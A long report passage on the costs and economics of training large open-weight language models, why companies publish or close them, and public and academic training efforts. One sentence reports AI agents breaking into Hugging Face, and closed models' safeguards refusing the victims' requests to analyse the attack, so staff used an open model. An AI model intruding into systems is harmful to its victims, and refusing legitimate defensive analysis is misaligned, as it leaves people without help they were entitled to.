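Training on 4,000 GPUs for 60 days takes 5.76 million GPU-hours, which would cost $23 million at a rent of $4 per GPU-hour, or $11.5 million at $2. An owner who pays $60,000 per GPU and uses it constantly for four years spends $1.70 an hour on it, plus about 25 cents for electricity. A cloud company also has to cover idle time and make a profit, so $4 is a plausible rent, though the real rate depends on the length of the contract and how scarce chips are.

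### How developers lower the bill

A mixture-of-experts design saves the most compute. Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four of them for each token, plus one that every token passes through. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters would need 19 times as much compute as Large 4 to train on the same number of tokens. This comparison overstates the saving, because the dense model would probably be more capable, but a dense model of equal capability would still need several times as much compute. The mixture-of-experts design does require more memory and faster links.

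Better algorithms reduce the computation per token or the number of tokens needed. Ordinary attention, the part of a model that relates words to each other, compares every token with all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Solar Open 2 replaces three out of every four attention layers with a kind whose computation grows only in proportion to the length, and reports that this cuts memory and computation to about a quarter for texts of up to 1 million tokens.

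Developers can often copy these improvements from each other. AliceAI-Foundation uses DeepSeek's method of spreading work evenly across experts and a more efficient form of attention that Moonshot published. Moonshot had to pay for the experiments that produced its design, but other developers can read the results for free, so following the open frontier costs less than leading it.

Better data can have a similar effect. A.X K2 is about the size of DeepSeek-V3 but took roughly half the compute to train, because SK Telecom used 8.5 trillion carefully chosen tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. By the company's own assessment, the model is competitive with leading open models.

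Distillation saves money by training a model on the answers of a stronger one that somebody else has already paid to train. R&D World's *China's Kimi K3 comes close to Fable benchmarks* gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5. At that price, a developer would pay $500,000 for a million answers of 10,000 tokens each. Producing answers of the same quality through reinforcement learning could cost much more, and the developer might not succeed.

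A distilled model still needs pre-training, and its developer depends on access to the stronger model. Distillation may also work better for some skills than for others. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3's weaker results in mathematics and computer security could be a sign of distillation. Mistral says it used distillation much less than its competitors did.

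Developers can also distil their own models, as Moonshot did with its nine specialist models. This makes post-training easier to organise, since different teams can work on different skills, but the developer has to pay to train all the specialists.

### Serving the model

A model is trained once, but the total arithmetic needed to serve it grows with use. Producing a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on one. Large 4 would therefore have to process about 170 trillion tokens before serving it had taken as much arithmetic as the upper estimate for training.

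Very large models need expensive hardware to run, even for a single user. K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 tightly linked accelerators. At $60,000 each, they would cost nearly $4 million. Large 4 is much easier to run. Its compressed version takes up about 610 gigabytes and needs four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, as Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4*.

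A popular model can also make it harder to train the next one, because a company with a limited supply of chips has to divide them between serving customers and training. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because demand was straining its computing capacity, DIGITIMES reported in *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026). Publishing the weights can help, since other firms can then serve the model on their own hardware.

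### Power and larger runs

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training. Mistral's 4,000 GPUs draw about 10 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts each. Over 60 days they would use 14 gigawatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $1.4 million, about 6% of the cost of renting the GPUs.

The difficulty is getting enough power in one place. With the same chips and the same two months, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 22,000 GPUs and 55 megawatts. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 220,000 GPUs and 550 megawatts, more than half of the 1 gigawatt that Mistral AI hopes to have by 2030 for customers and research combined. Taking 100 days instead of 60 would reduce the GPUs and power needed by 40%, but the total rent would stay the same. Epoch AI reports that US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, so some developers generate their own power in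 the meantime.

Training across several sites is a way around this limit. Epoch AI's study shows how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern US, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. The hypothetical model would have 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and would train on 2,000 trillion tokens.

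The sites would use data parallelism, so they would have to exchange data only once per weight update. Each update would cover 1.1 billion tokens, so the run would take 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, so that waiting adds no more than 5% to the training time. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Sending the data takes most of the remaining time, which is why the links need so much bandwidth.

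Epoch estimates that the fibre and switches for these links would cost $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the racks of GPUs. The run is larger than the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which Epoch expected data movement to become a problem, but that estimate assumed smaller batches. Larger batches give the GPUs more to calculate between exchanges of data.

Epoch still expects companies to prefer a single site when it can get enough power, because using several sites means more permits, more complicated software and more points of failure. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would fit on one large site. Linking sites would help most where no single location can supply several hundred megawatts, but it would not reduce the number of chips needed.

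The table compares three sizes of run, assuming Grace Blackwell GPUs running at 35% of peak speed for 60 days. The example models assume that all the compute goes into pre-training and that active parameters and tokens grow at the same rate. The 10²⁷ FLOP model would then need more than ten times as many tokens as AliceAI-Foundation's main stage, so a real developer would probably put much of the compute into reinforcement learning and synthetic data instead. The costs exclude staff, experiments and serving.

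| | Large 4, upper estimate | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| GPUs | 4,000 | 22,000 | 220,000 |
| GPU-hours | 5.8 million | 32 million | 320 million |
| Rent at $4 per GPU-hour | $23 million | $127 million | $1.3 billion |
| Purchase at $60,000 per GPU | $240 million | $1.3 billion | $13 billion |
| Power | 10 MW | 55 MW | 550 MW |
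| Electricity used | 14 GWh | 79 GWh | 790 GWh |
| Example: active parameters | 100 billion | 235 billion | 745 billion |
| Example: training tokens | 30 trillion | 71 trillion | 224 trillion |
| Sites | One | One | One very large site, or several linked ones |

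## Why do companies publish very large models, and will they continue?

Companies publish very large models mainly because free weights help them sell something else, such as cloud services, chips or installation work, or win customers from stronger rivals. About a dozen firms now publish models with several hundred billion parameters or more, and most of them have reason to continue. They have less reason to publish their very largest models, which cost the most and compete directly with their own paid products. In November 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of its newest flagship, while Alibaba kept its own closed.

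### What companies gain from open weights

Moonshot and DeepSeek use open weights to win users who might not otherwise trust them. A foreign company may not want to send its documents to a start-up in Beijing or Hangzhou, but it can run the start-up's model on its own servers or pay a local hosting firm. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, gives an example. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in analysing the attack, so its staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on their own machines.

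The strategy has worked well with developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models processed 1.2% of tokens in late 2024. By April 2026, models from Chinese labs processed more than 45% of the weekly total. OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so the Chinese share of the whole market is probably lower.

Moonshot turns this interest into revenue by selling access before it publishes the weights. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* reports that K3 was at first available only through Moonshot's own app and programming interface (API). The company had reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue the month before. It also began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. Few customers own the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for running K3,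 so many will keep paying somebody to run it for them.

Alibaba rents out computers, so it gains when developers build on its Qwen models and pay Alibaba to run the results. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that developers derived from Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models. The benefit to Alibaba is indirect, because any other cloud company can host those models too. It also doesn't depend much on Alibaba's largest model. Adapting a model with 2.4 trillion parameters takes a large cluster, so most of the derivatives must come from smaller models. Alibaba could keep the developers who use those even if it stopped publishing its largest one.

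Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains or runs large models. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* that the company is reportedly spending $26 billion on open models, and that it will profit if the models create more demand for chips than they cost to build. Nvidia loses little when another firm hosts its model without paying for it, as long as that firm uses Nvidia's chips.

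Mistral sells the service of installing and adapting models for companies and governments that want to keep their data and control the system themselves. Nobody can cut these customers off from weights they already hold. The American start-up Reflection AI makes a similar offer to US allies. According to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*, the US government brokered a deal in March under which Reflection will help South Korea develop its own AI. However, a firm can give a customer the weights under a private contract without publishing them, so customers' desire for control doesn't fully explain why firms publish. That decision also depends on the publicity and trust that publishing brings.

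Meta originally published Llama partly to weaken its rivals. In an open letter in July 2024, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving Llama away cost it little revenue. It also put pressure on the prices of companies that did sell access, and made Meta less likely to depend on a competitor's model.

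DeepSeek has shown how much a cheap open model can hurt other developers. In September 2026 it released V4.1-Flash under the permissive MIT licence, at an off-peak price of $0.60 per million output tokens (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, 2026). Shares in MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba fell sharply (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek pushes out 'faster, leaner' updated AI model*). All three companies also publish open models, so such price-cutting could drive other open developers out of business.

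### What they lose

The most direct cost of publishing a model is lost revenue. Other firms can host the model without having to recover the cost of training it, and they have undercut DeepSeek's prices in the past, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. The loss is smaller for a developer that is short of chips, because it couldn't have served all of the customers who went elsewhere. Some experts blamed a lack of computing power when DeepSeek's servers went down for about five hours in October.

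Some developers now use their licences to recover part of the money. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* explains that Moonshot's 2025 licence for K2 Thinking only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. The licence for K3.1 Pro keeps that condition. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it also requires companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot if they offer the model to others as a service and bill more than $20 million a year. Meta sets the same threshold for its newest open model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

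These licences let most users do as they like but require big hosting firms to negotiate. They weaken the argument that a company has to close its model to get paid. They also bring some of the largest Chinese models closer to American practice. The Manhattan Institute found that 81% of Chinese open models above 20 billion parameters used the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

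Rising training costs make it harder to justify giving a model away. Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks on the reinforcement learning alone for its first model, according to its account in Under30CEO's *Open Weight Models Get a Big Test With Reflection's Beam* (2026). That is about 7 million GPU-hours, more than Mistral Large 4's entire original two-month run, and would cost $28 million at $4 per hour. A company can treat $28 million as a marketing expense, but it would struggle to justify a billion dollars that way.

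Rivals can also use an open model as the starting point for their own. The Manhattan Institute notes that American firms built some of their largest open releases of 2026 on Chinese models. Rivals can also distil an open model without limit, because they can run it themselves without an account that the developer could block. The institute says that leading American labs don't publish even their older models partly because they fear distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3.

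A developer that is behind risks little by letting others copy its work, since it learns more from the leaders than they could learn from it. This would change if it caught up, so Moonshot's success could remove one of its reasons for publishing.

Misuse is harder to manage with open weights because the developer can't monitor users or withdraw the model. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. In response, the Chinese developers Tencent and Moonshot have weakened the models they publish by removing material on offensive hacking from the training data. In Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of a set of difficult security problems, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, so the published model kept most of the ability. Z.ai instead warned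 organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3.

Government policy could either restrict or encourage the release of large open models. The Chinese government has proposed export restrictions that could cover the most advanced Chinese models, while the US government wants American open models that it can offer to allies in place of Chinese ones. Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models* reports that US officials are planning more deals like the South Korean one.

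Investors have not yet forced open developers to stop publishing their models. Moonshot's latest funding round valued it at $50 billion, about 170 times its recurring revenue in June, and DeepSeek was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan ($12 billion) after initially seeking 50 billion. Both plan to list their shares in 2027. Investors who pay such prices expect revenue to grow enormously, and listed companies have to report their revenue every quarter.

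### Which companies are closing their best models?

Meta used to publish its best model but now publishes its second best. It replaced Llama with the Muse family in April 2026 and at first kept the main model, Muse Spark, closed. In August it released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. In October it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion total parameters. The model has twice as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but only about a tenth as many active ones.

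By then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it is keeping closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance. Meta also has a commercial reason that it did not have in 2024. It now sells developers access to its models through an API and offers a coding product based on them, so a free copy of its best model would compete with something it sells.

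Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing the weights. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company promised to release smaller open versions soon. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion total parameters, the same as Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights have been public since August. Alibaba therefore seems to have closed a line of models that used to be open.

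This is less striking given Alibaba's history, since it has usually sold its largest model and given away the smaller ones. It kept Qwen3-Max closed too, and The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Max as the first Max model with public weights. Qwen3.8-Max came out within weeks of Kimi K3, and The Decoder suggested that Alibaba was partly trying to disrupt its rival's momentum.

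China's proposed export rules may have influenced Alibaba, which launched Qwen4-Max the month after the commerce ministry announced them. But Moonshot published the larger K3.1 Pro between the announcement and Alibaba's launch, so the proposal was not enough on its own to stop a Chinese company from releasing a model of this size.

Alibaba also doesn't seem to have closed the model to charge a high price. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) gives a price of $4.50 per million output tokens, less than half the $10 Moonshot charges for K3.1 Pro. Closing the model does give Alibaba control over where it runs. Customers can only get Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's own services, while any cloud company can offer Kimi.

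Most other developers of large open models are still publishing their leading ones:

| Company | Recent leading model | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes, but large hosts need an agreement |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | Yes, under the MIT licence |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Yes |
| Mistral | Large 4 | Yes |
| Reflection AI | Beam | Yes |
| Tencent | Hy4 | Promised within days of its launch on 4 November |
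| Meta | Muse Wonder | No, but those of the weaker Muse Spark Open are |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | No, but Alibaba has promised smaller open versions |

The list shows that companies are still willing to publish strong models, but it is weaker evidence about very large ones. K3.1 Pro is the only open model in the table with more than 1 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion, about a third as many as the older V4-Pro, which it outperforms. DeepSeek (2026) calls V4.1-Flash the smallest model in a new family and says that a larger V4.1-Pro will follow. Whether DeepSeek publishes that model's weights will be better evidence of its intentions.

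The News' *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3* reports that Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, that Hy5 will be larger, and that Tencent's capital spending rose by 176% in a year to 52.8 billion yuan ($7.9 billion). Income from its other businesses lets Tencent fund open models for much longer than a start-up could. The company can also change its mind about publishing them, as Meta did, without going bankrupt.

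### The case for a consortium

In his April 2026 Interconnects essay, *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Lambert expects single companies to stop publishing models close to the frontier. Training is becoming more expensive, and he expects it to cost billions of dollars. As models improve, a company also gives up more revenue by publishing its best model instead of selling it. He therefore predicts that more and more companies will publish small and medium-sized models, while fewer will publish fully open models near the frontier.

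Meanwhile, many businesses will rely on open models and want new ones. None of them could afford to train a frontier model alone, but Lambert thinks many would pay a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if the consortium grew large enough. A fiftieth of the $1.3 billion rent for the 10²⁷ FLOP run is $26 million, about what Mistral's two-month run would cost at the same rates. In return, members would get some say over the model's design, such as its size, or early access to it.

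Lambert says his first instinct is to expect such a project to fail. Training a model takes a focused team with a clear idea of what it is building, and a consortium would be trying to please dozens of members. A reader commenting on the essay adds that the members would keep their best technical ideas to themselves.

The consortium also faces a free-rider problem, because once it publishes the weights, a company that paid nothing has the same model as one that paid $26 million. Early access benefits members only if the public release is delayed long enough to matter, and a long delay makes the model less useful to everyone else. A say in the design is worth most to companies with unusual needs, which are the hardest to meet with one model.

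The evidence since April is mixed. Lambert expected Reflection to release a strong, large mixture of experts and thought Meta might publish another open model, and both did so in October. He also predicted Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai would show signs of financial trouble in the coming years if they kept to their strategy. Moonshot's $50 billion valuation is evidence against this so far, but valuations can fall quickly and his prediction covers several years.

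A month later, in *How open model ecosystems compound* (2026), Lambert himself gave a reason why Chinese developers might last longer than outsiders expect. He argues that where all the leading developers are open, they can save on research, which takes most of the compute. Chinese companies therefore already share research costs as a consortium would, but without contracts or membership fees. This only works while most of them keep publishing, so each company that stops makes openness more expensive for the rest.

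### What Nvidia and American start-ups have delivered

The closest thing to a consortium is the Nemotron Coalition, in which Nvidia works with other model developers. Lambert describes it as Nvidia's attempt to fund and start a consortium by itself. None of the largest open models of 2026 seems to have come from the coalition. Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Ultra is about a fifth the size of Kimi K3.

An arrangement funded by one company also ends when that company loses interest. Lambert gives three reasons Nvidia might lose interest. Its models could become so good that they compete with those of its biggest customers. Those customers could design their own chips, and Nvidia would lose the profits that pay for its models. Or Nvidia could do so well that it decides to keep its best model for itself.

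Lambert's ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which began in 2025, calls for new US labs that specialise in open models, with 10,000 or more advanced GPUs. In an interview that July, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Nathan Lambert* (2025), he said that Alibaba's Qwen had displaced Llama as the usual basis for open research within three to five months. He argued that the US could fund fully open models for a fraction of what its leading companies spend on closed ones.

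Reflection AI is the private company that comes closest to answering that call. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, and it raised $2 billion the following year from Nvidia and others. It rents computing power from SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius in deals worth billions of dollars. Its first model, Beam, has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. The company published the weights and its post-training methods on 16 October (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*).

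Reflection says that Beam is competitive with GLM-5.2 while using a quarter to a third as much computing power on reasoning tasks. If so, it caught up with a Chinese model from June, which Z.ai had already replaced with GLM-5.3. That is a good result for a first model. Reflection also has 10,500 chips, as much hardware as the ATOM Project asked for. It has shown that an American start-up can raise the money for a large open model, but Beam has less than a fifth of K3's total parameters.

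Reflection's business also depends on openness more than Meta's does. Its chief executive argues that customers can own intelligence only if it is open (Constantin, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*, 2026). If the company closed its models, it would have to compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more revenue.

### Antitrust relief in exchange for open releases

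The Manhattan Institute proposes to give the leading closed developers a reason to publish. These companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, any company that used this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers who use open models could then plan around American releases, which are now occasional and voluntary.

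The institute acknowledges that the released models would have to beat Chinese open models, be safe enough to publish, and not threaten the companies' intellectual property. It believes that such models exist, but only in a narrow range.

Its own figures suggest that the margin is narrow. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the best Chinese open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. An American release would have to be less than about half a year behind the frontier to beat them, so companies would be giving away models they might still be selling. Those models would also have some of the hacking skills that an evaluator is supposed to keep out of public hands. A strict evaluator would leave the public with weaker models or none, while a lenient one would leave the security problem unsolved.

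The protection may not be valuable enough to persuade the companies either. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A company could therefore decide that it can already share what it needs to, decline the bargain and keep its models closed.

The releases could also hurt start-ups such as Reflection, whose business depends on open models. These start-ups would have to compete with free models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and investors might stop funding them. If the big companies later withdrew from the bargain, fewer independent developers would be left to replace them.

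The proposal might not lead to very large open models even if it worked. A company could meet a requirement to publish "capable" models by releasing efficient, modest-sized ones, which are cheaper to train and reveal less about its flagship. Companies could easily satisfy a rule that specified the number of parameters by adding experts, so Congress would have to define capability by test results and keep raising the standard.

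### How far the company route depends on a few firms

American, Chinese and European companies all publish open models with roughly 500 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and their reasons differ, so the supply does not depend on any single company. If chip sales stopped paying for Nvidia's models, Mistral would still have customers who want to run models themselves, and Tencent would still have its other businesses to fund its models.

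Export restrictions or a fall in investors' enthusiasm for AI could affect all the Chinese companies at once. The Manhattan Institute found that in almost every month of 2026 the largest Chinese open release was bigger than the largest American one. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the largest new open models would probably have at most about 1 trillion parameters, at least until Mistral, Meta or Reflection trained something bigger.

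Company releases of open models above 2 trillion parameters depend heavily on Moonshot. Alibaba is the only other company that has clearly published a model of that size, and it has kept the successor closed. Moonshot plans to sell shares to the public in early 2027 and already makes large hosting firms sign agreements. It could follow Alibaba and sell access to its flagship while publishing only smaller models, and it would still get most of the benefits of openness. The most likely replacements are DeepSeek, if it publishes V4.1-Pro, and Tencent, with Hy5, but neither has committed to releasing a model larger than K3.

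## Could a national or academic collaboration build the largest open model?

Public institutions already own supercomputers that could train a model on the scale of Kimi K3, but none has given a whole machine to one language model for long enough. The largest public training run with published figures, for Switzerland's Apertus, used a sixth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and only about 6% of what its supercomputer can do in a year. A government could probably train the largest open model without buying new chips, but most governments have other uses for their machines, and some advisers tell them to leave training large models to companies.

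### What public projects have trained

BLOOM came out of BigScience, a research workshop that started in May 2021 and lasted about a year. The model's documentation, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), lists the French government, Hugging Face and the contributors' own organisations as funders. GENCI, the French agency that provides supercomputers for research, granted about €3 million worth of time on one called Jean Zay. BigScience used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for three and a half months, or 1.08 million GPU-hours.

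No single budget paid for the people. The acknowledgements in *BLOOM* (2022), the project's paper, list French and Dutch research grants for individual authors, storage from Hugging Face, and computing donated by the cloud company CoreWeave. The model had 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens:

6 × 1.76 × 10¹¹ × 3.66 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, which granted time on its Alps machine. According to Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, the main run used up to 4,096 GPUs and about 6 million GPU-hours to train 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

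6 × 7.0 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The Apertus developers' own estimate of its training compute is slightly higher, at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute for public models grew 16-fold in the three years between BLOOM and Apertus, but closed developers increased theirs much faster. Google's PaLM, the largest closed model when BLOOM came out, took about six times as much compute as BLOOM, while Grok 4 took about 80 times as much as Apertus.

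K2-Horizon, from the university in Abu Dhabi, took less compute than Apertus. It took a sixteenth as much as Llama 3.1 405B and about an eighth of the upper estimate for K3.

| Model | Total / active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion / all | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 384 A100s | 1.08 million |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion / all | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | up to 4,096 A100s | about 7 million |
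| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion / all | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | up to 4,096 GH200s | about 6 million |
| OLMo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion / all | about 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | up to 1,024 H100s | about 1.4 million |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | 375 billion / 23 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | – | – |
| *For comparison:* Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion / all | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about 16,000 H100s | about 31 million |

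Among publicly funded efforts, Abu Dhabi's has come closest to operating like a company. The government pays, few partners have to agree, and its Technology Innovation Institute rented chips to train Falcon 180B instead of waiting for a public supercomputer. But the institute has not kept building at that scale. The largest model in its 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, funds its OLMo models partly with its founder's money. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation granted Ai2 $75 million for open models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million. This $152 million has to last five years and cover staff, experiments and several generations of models. If all of it went to renting recent chips at $4 per GPU-hour, it would buy about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

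OpenEuroLLM has less money and more partners. Twenty universities, research institutes, companies and computing centres began the project in February 2025, with Charles University in Prague as coordinator. They have €37.4 million for three years, including €20.6 million from the EU, and apply separately for time on European supercomputers. They aim to build a family of open models that covers all the EU's official languages.

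In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five company-led teams for a sovereign model programme worth about 530 billion won ($390 million). The ministry supplies chips and data, and eliminates teams in stages. SK Telecom, one of the five, has since built A.X K2, which has nearly twice as many parameters as K2-Horizon but counts as a company model built with a public subsidy.

India is funding both a start-up and an academic consortium. Its government gave the start-up, Sarvam, subsidised use of 4,096 H100s, and Sarvam published a model with 105 billion parameters in 2026. The government also awarded about 988 crore rupees ($110 million) to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, to build models of up to 1 trillion parameters. BharatGen's February 2026 model had 17 billion parameters.

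### Slices of a shared machine

Public supercomputers serve many kinds of science, so each project gets only a share of the computing time. Alps could supply about 94 million GPU-hours a year on its 10,752 GH200 chips, and Apertus's main training run used 6 million. France's allocations look similar. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports 574,564 GPU-hours for Lucie, a model with 7 billion parameters. That is roughly 5% of the annual capacity of Jean Zay's newest section.

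Sharing a supercomputer also slows a training run. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, describe how other users' jobs competed with Apertus for storage, which made its speed vary from run to run until the engineers moved its data to faster disks. The project also caused problems for others. Preparing the training text temporarily reduced the storage available to other users. When researchers checked which websites had opted out of AI training, their requests looked so much like a cyberattack that outside internet providers raised the alarm.

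The engineers could move computers between groups of users, which helped Apertus meet its deadline. At other times, higher-priority work took most of the machine, and the engineers could guarantee only some minimum progress on Apertus. A storm also interrupted the lake-water cooling. The core of the project took about eight months from preparation to release, including about three for the main training run of the largest model.

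Some of these problems would affect anyone new to training at this scale, and CSCS had never hosted a complete training run of this size. A company with its own AI cluster would also run into faulty drivers, but it would do so on every run and keep the people who know how to fix them. CSCS has kept many of the fixes, so its next run should waste less time.

### Procurement, people and repeat spending

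Governments buy computers slowly. Europe's supercomputing body chose Jülich in Germany as the site for JUPITER, its first exascale machine, in June 2022. The contract followed in October 2023 and the inauguration in September 2025. By then Nvidia was already selling the successor to JUPITER's GH200 chips. Companies also wait for chips, as Mistral has, but they can rent computing power from a cloud firm in the meantime, while a public project usually has to use its funder's machine.

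Public teams are also small. The Apertus report lists a core team of 17 people and three leads, plus about 70 other contributors, many of them students or staff with other duties. Mistral's science team alone has about 300 people. Universities can rarely match what AI companies pay, so people they train go on to work for those companies.

The shortage of people may matter as much as the shortage of chips. Training Apertus took about twice as much compute as training Moonshot's Kimi K2, but Kimi K2 came out two months earlier and was much stronger at coding and other practical tasks. Moonshot used a mixture of experts, while the Swiss team behind Apertus trained a dense model. In April 2026, Coles and colleagues were still testing how well Alps would run mixtures of experts.

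Post-training is another weakness. When the Swiss engineers scaled up reinforcement learning, they found that much of the software was designed for small experiments. For example, programs on the same computer picked network ports at random and sometimes chose the same one. The chance of a clash was 0.6% in a small run but 78% across 256 nodes, or about 1,000 GPUs. Each attempted fix required building a new version of the software package, which could take 8 to 10 hours.

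Companies also learn from their users' conversations, a source of data that universities mostly lack. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that since September 2026, users of the chatbot from the Swiss firm Proton have been able to choose Apertus and donate anonymised chats to the researchers. This is a sensible remedy, but it will probably yield much less data than a popular commercial chatbot because users must explicitly agree to contribute.

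Academic builders often have goals other than making the strongest chatbot. In Communications of the ACM's *Can Artificial Intelligence be Open Sourced*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford argues that public computing should produce models with different goals, such as models of proteins, which may have great scientific but little commercial value. That is a good reason to fund public computers, but also a reason not to expect them to produce the largest language model, because GPU time spent on protein models can't be used to train on text.

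Finally, a project that wanted to stay at the open frontier would need a new model roughly every year, but public grants typically run for three to five years, with the amount fixed at the start. BigScience never trained a successor to BLOOM. Apertus reached version 1.5 in July 2026, and version 2.0 is due in 2027, but the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website still offers models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the same sizes as in 2025.

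### What public builders do better

Public projects can publish everything because they don't sell access to the model and have no commercial secrets to protect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The report cites the Swiss model, whose weights, data and training code are all public, as an example of what is possible.

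They can also be stricter about where the text comes from. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers what they may collect. The Apertus team applied the opt-outs that sites had posted by January 2025 to text that others had collected years earlier, before the owners had objected. It also filtered out personal information and dropped post-training data whose licences didn't allow the use.

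Another technique, the Goldfish objective, stops the model from memorising text. Models are normally trained to predict every token in a passage. The Goldfish objective excludes some tokens from the error calculation, so the model never learns to fill those gaps from memory and tends to diverge from the original text when reproducing the passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this worked even for passages repeated 128 times in training, with no apparent loss of ability on other tasks.

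These rules put the Swiss team at a disadvantage. A company that ignores opt-outs has more text to choose from, and one that distils a closed model against its terms of use gets good answers cheaply. The Swiss team also still depended partly on a company, since it filtered its post-training data with a classifier based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

Language coverage is the clearest case of public builders doing what companies have little reason to do. Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of its pre-training data was not in English. Many of those languages have too few paying customers to interest a company. But training on them adds little to scores on English coding tests, where the leading open models compete.

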